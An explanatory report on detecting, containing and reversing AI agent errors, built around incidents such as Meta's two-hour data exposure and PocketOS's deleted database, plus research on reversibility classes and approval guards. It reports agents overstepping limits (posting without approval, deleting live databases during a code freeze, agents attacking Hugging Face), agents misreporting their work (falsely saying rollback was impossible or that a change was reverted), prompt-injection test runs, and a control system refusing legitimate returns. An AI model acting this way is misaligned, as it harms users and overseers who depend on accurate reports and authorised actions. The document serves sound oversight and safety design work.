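# Detecting and reversing errors made by AI agents, compared with preventing them

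## What prevention and containment mean, shown on a two-hour data exposure at Meta

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that carries out tasks by calling tools which read or change real systems. It may search a database, delete a file or refund a customer, for example. The people who run agents have two ways to limit the damage from mistakes. Prevention means any control that acts before a harmful action takes effect, including requiring a human to approve the action. Containment means noticing, stopping and reversing a harmful action after it has taken effect. A March 2026 incident at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, helps explain both because the chain of events was short and involved no attacker.

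A Meta software engineer was using an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, citing internal communications and an incident report, wrote that the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen the answer. The colleague followed its advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours Meta employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to view.

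Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". The Verge reported that the exposure lasted "almost" two hours and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reported "over" two, though both outlets credit The Information's reporting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the incident to 18 March, the day Meta confirmed the story, but The Information placed it in the week before.

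Clayton also told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". That is right about the data, since a person had to act on the advice, but it slightly understates what the agent did by posting. Publishing on a forum changes a real system, and the agent did it without approval. Some retellings leave out the human step. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* says the post itself exposed the data, and VentureBeat describes an agent operating with privileged access. Neither version fits Meta's account, and neither outlet gives evidence for its version. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, drew a more useful lesson in ITPro, which is that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output.

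### The timeline from error to restoration

It helps to treat the wrong post and the wrong change as separate errors, because the clock that matters most starts with the change. The exposure window is the time from a harmful change taking effect to the moment someone stops it. Detection time is the part of that window before anyone notices. Recovery time runs from stopping the error to restoring normal service. So:

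exposure window = detection time + time from noticing the error to stopping it

total disruption = exposure window + recovery time

| Moment | Its place on the timeline | What is public about it at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts its answer | First error; the data is still closed | That it happened, but not when |
| The colleague's change takes effect | Exposure window opens | No time given |
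| Someone notices | Detection time ends | Neither who nor when |
| Someone closes the access | Exposure window ends, recovery time begins | About two hours after the window opened |
| Normal service returns | Recovery time ends | No time given |

The published figure of two hours covers the whole exposure, but anyone designing a backstop would learn more from knowing how long it took to notice the problem and how long it took to fix it. If nobody noticed for an hour and fifty minutes and responders then closed the access in ten, Meta would have a monitoring problem. If someone raised the alarm after ten minutes and responders spent the rest of the time working out what to change back, faster alerts would have helped Meta very little.

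Meta has not said which of these happened. INCIBE's *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, credits Meta's security teams with detecting the exposure and says access was immediately restricted. But it cites only two news articles and nothing from Meta, so its account is best treated as unconfirmed. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reports that Meta revoked the unintended permissions, which is plausible, but it names no source. ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had disclosed no specific remediation steps.

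Meta's general practice is better documented. At @Scale (2023), an engineering conference, Meta engineers described detection and alerting systems that continuously query monitoring data. When those systems find a problem, they notify a person, and responders from different parts of the company look for the root cause and a quick way to limit the effects. It is not known whether the March incident followed this process. Overly broad access doesn't make anything crash, so it may well not have triggered an automatic alert.

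Incident times are comparable only if organisations start counting from the same point. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said it had contained a security incident with agents under test "within roughly one hour of discovery" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). That hour excludes the time taken to detect the incident, which Meta's two hours include.

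Recovery time depends heavily on the kind of error. Closing access to exposed data stops the harm and also completes much of the recovery. If an agent deletes a database, someone can stop the agent in seconds, but getting the records back can still take a long time.

### Approval before the effect, detection after it

If the forum tool had held the agent's answer until the engineer approved it, the engineer would have been a preventive control. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, describes a review that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and resumes accordingly. Because the answer isn't posted during the pause, there is nothing to undo if the engineer rejects it.

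If the agent instead posts first, and the engineer notices and deletes the post a minute later, anyone on the forum can read the advice and act on it in the meantime. Whether harm follows depends on who happens to see it. This is containment, even though the same engineer may make the same judgement about the text and might describe both cases as "checking what the agent wrote".

The two kinds of control fail in different ways, so they need different measurements. An approver fails by approving a harmful action, and the approval step offers no protection after that. The natural measure is the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a control lets through. A preventive control can also stop a harmless action, which is called a false block. Someone who watches for errors afterwards fails by noticing them late or not at all, so the relevant measures are detection time, the exposure window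 and recovery time. The Meta incident is one miss, and a miss rate can't be calculated from it because nobody outside the company knows how many wrong answers from the same agent Meta's engineers caught before acting on them.

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these distinctions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to several fields whose uses of it have since merged. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for further training. Legal language is similarly broad. According to the same paper, the European Union's AI Act expects human overseers to be able to intervene in a system and to reverse its outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a research seminar on human oversight, expresses the hope that oversight will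 prevent bad outcomes, but also counts correcting an output and halting a process as interventions. A broad definition is reasonable for a field that wants common ground, but it is too broad for judging whether a particular backstop is adequate. A company could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop if someone reads a log once a week.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a finer distinction from Baum and Laux. A person *in* the loop makes a contribution that the process needs to produce any output. A person *on* the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, modify or override the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and therefore sees individual harm late.

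These terms are an improvement, but they describe the person's position, whereas the difference between prevention and containment depends on whether the effect has happened yet. A supervisor on the loop who cancels a payment while it is still in a queue has prevented it. Acting after the money has gone out is containment, and the supervisor may have to ask for the money back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies this test to agents that consult someone only after committing an irreversible action, and calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

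The Meta colleague who followed the advice was in the loop in the strictest sense under Baum and Laux's definition, because the exposure would not have happened without that person's act. Clayton similarly said that other checks by that engineer would have avoided the incident. A human whose action the process requires is therefore only a possible preventive control. That person can prevent an error only if they examine what the agent produced and know enough to find it wrong.

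Whether an action counts as prevention or containment also depends on the harm in question. Deleting the agent's post before the colleague read it would have contained the bad post and prevented the data exposure. A designer therefore has to name the harm before deciding which controls would prevent it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that requiring approval for every action, which would make containment unnecessary, becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends requiring approval at selected points, monitoring agents, and reviewing actions in batches. Some actions will then take effect before anyone has looked at them, and containment is the only protection people can still provide against errors in those actions.

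### What closing the access could and could not reverse

Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect that cannot be erased, such as a refund after a wrongful charge. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical software, gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. An action is irreversible if neither rollback nor compensation can remove its effect.

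For the forum post, rollback would have meant restoring the thread to how it was before the agent posted, and compensation would have meant leaving the post up and adding a correction underneath. Once the colleague had acted on the advice, neither would have ended the data exposure, because the harm was now in another system.

The word "rollback" can also be misleading when applied to an agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between the agent's context (the text and information it is working from) and the state of the outside world. An operator can always return the context to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the outside world, depending on what the agent did. If Meta had rolled its agent back to the moment before it answered, the answer would still have been on the forum.

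Reversal at Meta closed the access. The responders may have restored the earlier access rules from a record, which would be a rollback, or written new rules, which may have had the same result. Either way, this stopped any further reading but could not undo reading that had already happened. Anyone who had opened a file during those two hours still knew what was in it, and in that respect a disclosure is irreversible.

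Meta's statement doesn't establish how much anyone read, because an employee can look at a record without mishandling it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that a source saw no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access or made the data public, but adds that this may have been luck. How much that lack of evidence means depends on how completely Meta's systems logged who opened what, which the company has not described. The Tech Portal points out that Meta also hasn't disclosed how much data was exposed, what kind it was, or how many engineers could see it.

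Software can make this kind of uncertainty worse by offering an undo button that appears to cover everything. *Task-State Governance* proposes that a rollback screen should mark the effects it cannot offset, so that the operator doesn't assume that restoring the system has reversed everything. Even an action that someone can compensate for later may cause serious harm in the meantime, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) observes.

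All the lasting harm from a disclosure accumulates before access is closed. Suppose, as a simplification, that employees open the exposed records at a steady rate of *r* an hour and that responders close access after *T* hours. Employees will have read the records about *r* × *T* times, and no later step can undo those readings. Closing Meta's exposure after one hour instead of two would have halved that number, whereas a more thorough rollback at the two-hour mark would not have changed it.

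## How long past agent errors lasted before people stopped them

Meta said its incident lasted two hours in total but published almost nothing about the steps in between. Most accounts of other agent errors give just as little detail. The fullest timeline comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An agent did all its damage there in nine seconds, and the company then went more than a day without its data.

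### PocketOS: nine seconds of deletion, more than a day without the data

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the episode on X while it was still going on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he wrote that a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test copy of the system when a credential mismatch blocked it. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. That volume held the live database, and the backups PocketOS relied on were deleted with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

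Crane noticed the deletion almost at once. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions in public posts on X. He quotes Cooper as replying that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers, which were car rental firms, could work again, but with large gaps in their records. Crane spent the Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings.

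On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out" and restored it within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed that he restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

Crane's two posts are hard to reconcile. If Cooper replied on X soon after the deletion, he found out about it on Friday. Crane also complains in the first post that Cooper had not responded publicly, although the post quotes a reply from him. Most likely, the recovery began only after a direct conversation much later, not after the short exchange on social media. An alert can therefore reach the right person without anyone starting work on the problem.

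The "30-hour outage" in many retellings is also imprecise. Crane wrote his first post 30 hours into the incident, when he still had no recovery date. If the agent deleted the volume between noon and 6 p.m. on Friday, and the data returned between Crane's first post and the end of Sunday, the current data was missing for 30 to 60 hours. The half-hour repair accounted for less than 2% of that time.

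Accounts of how much data was recovered also changed over the week. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab states that the customer is back up "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway had kept separate copies offsite, but its interface made the backups look unavailable after the deletion. Neither company has explained how PocketOS merged the recovered records with those that people re-entered by hand over the weekend. Crane had expected that matching customer accounts to payment records, one part of the clean-up, would take weeks, so normal service may have returned some time after the data did.

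Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletions made through this interface were immediate and permanent. The employee was quoting Railway's documentation, which turned out to be wrong in PocketOS's case. It is unclear whether an agent caused the 13 April deletion or whether an offsite copy of the volume existed.

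### Other deletions and outages

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recount that the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. How much time the user lost as a result is not known, but a user who believes such a statement stops looking for a way to restore the data and starts rebuilding it by hand.

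Agents also wrongly claim to have fixed their errors. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the change and that no differences remained, but some did. The developer reported losing several hours to this and a related crash. Anyone who relied on the agent's claim would have underestimated how long the error lasted.

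In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal web project and gave a more honest account of what had happened. The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) relays on a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. (The title quotes the agent: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame.") The agent ran a command that clears any database it is given to use as scratch space, and gave it the live one. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer what it had done.

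Antipov estimates that the whole episode lasted about ten minutes. The command reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and two of them disappeared. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and copies held elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's claim that in September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, and a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700.

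Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour outage, which Amazon attributes to user error and overly broad permissions. Those causes may explain how the harmful action became possible, but not why the outage lasted so long. Like the two hours for Meta's incident, the 13 hours is a total with no breakdown.

The most recent case, from October 2026, may not have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that a production company gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* quotes TV4's programme director,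 Mia Lindqvist, as adding "not AI", but Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she did not rule AI out.

Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that Lindqvist also called the claim about an agent untrue. Her direct denial is stronger evidence than one outlet's reading of her tone, although a "human factor" could include a person who gave an agent too much access. Wang and colleagues also list this incident as one whose sources contradict the headline. The backup of the deleted edit failed, and only the raw footage survived. Editors have to re-edit the whole season, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

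### Errors that went unnoticed for days or months

All of these errors removed something that people were using or about to use. An error that leaves everything running can last far longer. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for a setup that should have cost about $30. The setup cost roughly $400 a month, so checking the first month's bill would have saved most of the money.

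Three cases at AI companies took days or months to come to light. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, a machine-written catalogue entry, notes that OpenAI failed to detect the attack for days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it detected it within five days of the start at most. OpenAI, which was in a position to switch the agents off, traced the attack to them on 20 July, nine days after it began and a week after it ended.

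An OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal in Australia on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and between ten and forty days after learning of it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had caused incidents during tests, the earliest in April. That incident went unnoticed for at most three to four months, and possibly less, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it.

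The table puts the cases together. A dash marks a detail that the published accounts leave out or leave unclear.

| Case | How fast the harm happened | Who noticed, and when | When it stopped | When service returned | What was never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | – | – | – | After a rollback | – |
| Kiro, Amazon | – | – | – | After 13 hours | – |
| PocketOS (mostly the founder's account; the host confirms the repair time) | 9 seconds | Founder, within 10 minutes | Deletion ran to its end | Partly by Saturday; data back by Sunday | Nothing, according to the host |
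| Claude Opus 5 (one Reddit post) | About 10 minutes | The agent, after a few minutes | Agent halted itself | After a rebuild | A smaller part of the data |
| 48,218 files (one deleted Reddit post) | 103 seconds | – | – | – | – |
| *The Challenge Sverige* (agent's role disputed) | – | – | – | Premiere moved to 2027 | The finished edit |
| Cloud bill (one user's report) | About $400 a month | Developer, after six months | – | Service never failed | $2,400 |
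| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Attack ended 13 July | – | – |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Disclosed 30 July | – | – | – |

An exposure window that ends when somebody steps in does not describe fast deletions well. At PocketOS, the agent finished before anyone could react, so noticing quickly could not reduce the number of records deleted, only allow recovery to start sooner.

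### Whether finding the error and the right person took longer than the repair

The PocketOS case suggests that people usually spend most of an incident noticing the error and reaching someone who can fix it, and that the technical repair is short. The other cases only partly support this.

PocketOS is the only case with separate times for noticing, getting help and repairing. Noticing took ten minutes at most, so the long delay came entirely between the first alert and the conversation that started the recovery. In the Opus 5 case, the agent reported the error within minutes, the developer had nobody else to reach, and rebuilding the site was very probably the longest step. Recutting a deleted television season will take months, whether a person or an agent deleted it. For Kiro and Meta only the total time is known, and for Replit even the total is unknown. The slow cases had long detection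 times, but their repair times are unknown, so the two can't be compared.

People seem to notice an error quickly when it breaks something they are using, but slowly when everything keeps working, as with the cloud bill. Repair takes much longer if people have to recreate the work than if an intact copy exists. When another company holds the copy, as with PocketOS, the main delay is reaching the right person. These patterns come from about ten cases, several of them poorly documented, so they are more useful as a list of delays to look for than as evidence of how often each occurs.

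The PocketOS case is also weak evidence that slow responses are typical, because the slow response is part of the reason the case is known. Crane's first post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, was about his host, Railway, giving him no answer for over a day. If Railway had restored the data on Friday afternoon, he might have written a short thank-you note or nothing at all, and the case would not have been included here.

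### What larger collections of incidents add

A larger collection of incidents could in principle show how typical these cases are. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled the most relevant one, *The Agent Incident Registry*, from incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and press reports. They merged duplicates among 602 candidates, leaving 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

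Most of these records concern vulnerabilities or attacks. In 285 of them, researchers reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved actual harm. Another 110 concern attacks or attempted attacks in real use. The remaining 92 are failures with no attacker, like the cases above. In 82 of those, the agent itself acted, rather than a person acting on its output as at Meta.

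The registry doesn't supply the missing times either. Its fields cover the type of system, the agent's autonomy, what triggered the event, the consequences, the safeguards and any remediation, but Kumar and colleagues describe no field for when someone noticed an error, stopped it or restored service. They tried to record whether the effects were reversible, but left that field out of their analysis because too few sources contained the information. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the controls performed. Nobody can calculate a typical exposure window from these records, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail or how well controls work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

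Al Hasan and Biswas have a larger set of everyday mistakes. They filtered 16,586 reports that users had filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and confirmed 547 safety failures of coding agents, 170 of which involved data loss. Filing a report takes a few minutes, so the set probably includes many errors too small for newspapers to cover, but it leaves out any that nobody bothered to report. Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of each failure by the damage and the effort needed to fix it, but they don't list how long it lasted.

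Existing records can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open for each, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. A duration is the kind of detail they usually had to correct. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, another machine-written entry, still lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but omits the recovery.

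### Why quick catches are missing from the record

Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported". Suppose an agent deletes a table, and an engineer sees the alert and restores the table from a copy before any customer notices. The engineer has no reason to write about it, and the company may prefer that nobody does. Their data are consistent with this, since 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker caused actual harm. In a workplace that catches errors even moderately well, one would expect harmless failures to be far more common.

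This can distort the apparent length of errors enormously. Imagine 100 errors, of which staff catch 99 after one minute each, while the last goes on for 30 hours. The average error lasts about 19 minutes. Now assume that an error's chance of becoming public is proportional to its duration *T*. The expected duration of a published error is then

E[*T*²] / E[*T*]

which in this example is about 28 hours. Someone who learned about agents only from published incidents would conclude that errors typically last more than a day, although 99 out of 100 were over in a minute. The real relation between duration and publicity is unknown and surely less tidy, but the direction of the bias is hard to doubt.

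Some of the longest-lasting errors are also missing, because nobody can report an error they never noticed. The developer noticed the cloud bill because it had grown so large. A similar mistake costing $20 a month might have continued for years.

Better reporting would help, but only up to a point. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which combines multiple reports of an event into one incident. Even so, NASA states that readers cannot infer from its reports how often such events occur in total. An organisation that wants to know its own typical exposure window also has to log the errors it catches quickly, and record the time of each step from the harmful change to the return of normal service.

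## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

At PocketOS and SaaStr, people learned what they could restore only after the data was gone, and in both cases their first information was wrong. To find this out in advance, a designer can first list every tool the agent can call and ask what someone could restore after a mistake with each one, who could restore it, and for how long.

A copy of the data is of little use to people who can't reach it. PocketOS's data survived, but only Railway could restore it. Copies also expire, so whether an action can be undone depends partly on how quickly people notice the error. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices a wrong change for six months, the change is permanent.

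### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi sort actions into five classes. They judge each action from the position of whoever is acting (the "principal"), with the access the principal already has, and assume that the tool works as intended.

| Class | Definition | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
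| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside its control has observed the change | Saving a new version of some code in Git, a version-control system | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which can leave a trace after someone removes it | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
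| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Changing who may open a folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | A disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

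R1 corresponds to rollback and R2 to compensation. R3 is useful because it covers effects that somebody can reverse but the agent and its operator cannot. The PocketOS deletion belongs in R3, though anyone who believed Railway's documentation would have put it in R4. That mistake would have mattered little at the design stage, because both R3 and R4 require a human decision before the agent acts.

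A designer has to assess severity separately, because the classes don't measure it. Sending an email with a typo is irreversible but harmless, while a restorable change to a hospital's medication list could injure someone before anyone restores the list.

### The three conditions for exact restoration

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state, the principal must be able to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two.

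The Meta exposure fails the third condition, however easily the responders could restore the old access rules.

Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because nobody can undo a disclosure. They don't let an operator lower that class as long as the action discloses anything. But when a notification is incidental, such as an automatic notice triggered by editing a support ticket, the class depends on whether someone can restore the ticket. They admit that the boundary between intended deliveries and incidental notifications needs clearer guidance. A reviewer who counts every notice as a disclosure will rate far more actions as irreversible.

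### Why one tool can fall into several classes

A tool's name rarely determines its class, because the same tool can have different effects. A tool that runs database commands can read a row or erase a table, depending on the text the agent passes to it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool a base class for its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for narrower uses. For example, a file-editing tool drops to R0 when the agent asks only for a preview. Any unrecognised call counts as R4.

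The lowering rules have to describe a use that is known to be safe, rather than just check that a command contains no alarming word. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads, but it can call a function that changes something. A tool that looks harmless can also have an unsafe option. During the study, an AI system recommended R0 for a browser search tool and missed that the tool could write its output to a file.

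Whether an action can be undone also depends on the environment. Overwriting a private file is irreversible if no copy exists and restorable if the system saves one first. An operator can lower the class to R1 on that basis, but must state what the system saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. If the system can't confirm the copy before the call, the original class applies. *Parallax* (2026) describes a similar mechanism that takes a snapshot before any destructive action, but states that snapshots cannot guarantee reversal of effects outside the system. Restoring a file doesn't reverse a payment or unsend an email that the same action triggered. It can also erase a colleague's later work, as Waghmare and Sufi found in recovery experiments.

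### How the registry's labels held up

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 62.1% of the tools R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. Among the tools that can change anything, 57% are R4.

These draft labels were made with AI assistance and are based on the broadest use of each tool. A general tool for writing to a database counts as R4 even if most people use it for small, reversible changes. The tools weren't selected at random, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a typical company's agents can do.

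Sufi checked the registry's labels for 150 of the tools, rating 148 and leaving two open for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Most matches were at the two ends of the scale. His ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes in between. Only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable kept that label. If the same pattern held across the whole registry, the irreversible share would rise from 21.5% to about 31%, although that estimate is based on only a few ratings in some classes.

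The review is weak evidence about who was right, because Sufi is a co-author and approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Waghmare and Sufi say that this is not independent agreement. Still, the direction of the disagreement is a warning to designers. It seems easy to recognise an action that changes nothing or one that nobody can undo, but much harder to establish that an action is restorable. An R1 label is best treated as a claim to test before anyone relies on it.

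The hints that MCP tools can carry, such as "read-only" or "destructive", can't fully replace this work. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints on 481 tools that had comparable ones, 118 tools ended up in a different class from the registry's. For 61 of them, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval, and in 20 of those cases the agent could have proceeded under the hints without the human approval that the registry required. The hints also can't express compensation, and the MCP specification warns against trusting them unless they come from a trusted source.

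### Whether the classes catch more harmful actions

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on two sets of simulated tasks. In 949 of the runs, the material given to the agent contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action.

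The paper then compares rules for when the agent should have stopped to ask. Under the simplest rule, the agent asks before every action that writes anything. A "session guard" uses the five classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard classifies every call that could send information out as R4, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

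| Rule | Harmful actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more harmful actions with nine more requests. The last row shows that the whole gain depends on the assumption that visiting a web page can leak data. The assumption is reasonable, because the address an agent requests can itself carry information to whoever runs the site. All 11 extra cases come from tasks set in a Slack workspace. A designer could probably have caught the same actions without sorting actions into five classes, by using the simple write rule and adding a check on web visits after the agent had read data.

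The classes also barely reduced interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, 119 would have finished without an approval request under the guard, compared with 118 under the write rule. In principle, an operator can require fewer approvals for restorable actions, but saving a copy before eligible file changes removed only one request from the harmless runs.

The replay can't show how much harm the guard would prevent, because a real pause would have changed what the agent did next, and a person might have approved the harmful action anyway. Waghmare and Sufi also had to classify the simulated tools themselves, and they tested only one model. They don't claim that the system reduces harm in real deployments. The case for sorting actions therefore depends less on this result than on whether sorting helps a designer see where containment could work at all.

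### Scores and ratios instead of classes

Some researchers prefer a number to a class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe software that looks for a sequence of undo steps before it lets an agent act. Each step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1, based on relations that a person has written down for each tool:

- If another tool exactly reverses the action, the score is *w*, that person's confidence in the relation.
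- If the action can be undone only under some condition, the score is *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If compensation leaves a loss, such as a rebooking fee, the score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable or has an outside effect, such as an email, the score is 0.

The whole sequence π is only as good as its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*) over all steps *u* in π

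The software blocks any action that scores below 0.80. At a confidence of 0.95, a rebooking with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and is blocked. Both inputs are human judgements, so the score is no more objective than a class, even though it looks precise.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service with six models. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but five did worse on retail. A plausible reason is that the software often refused returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for. An action that is hard to undo can still be correct, so a low reversibility score is a better reason to ask someone than to refuse.

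It is also unclear whether the scoring contributed anything, because the gains may have come from making fewer changes. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change improved the average score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang use four classes: idempotent (such as reading a file, which changes nothing however often the agent repeats it), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They have no separate class for effects that only someone else can reverse. They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

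ρ = number of idempotent and reversible tools ÷ number of all tools available

In the experiments, a user changed the instructions partway through a task, just after the agent had done something that conflicted with the new ones. Going back only as far as the first conflicting action worked about as well as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), and the agent discarded 0.78 steps on average instead of 11.41. An agent that had the new instructions from the start did best. The recovering agent scored within 0.19 points of it when all the tools were reversible (ρ = 1), but 0.44 to 0.77 points lower when some were compensable or irreversible. This supports the idea that an agent's tools limit how well it can recover, though the gap didn't widen steadily as ρ fell, and all the tools were simulated.

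Zhai, Li and Wang class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. The right class depends on the harm. A correction may well make up for a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help a customer whose medical details went to a stranger. Since an agent that writes free text could cause either kind of harm, R4 is the safer class for the email tool as a whole.

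### Why tools and tool calls give such different figures

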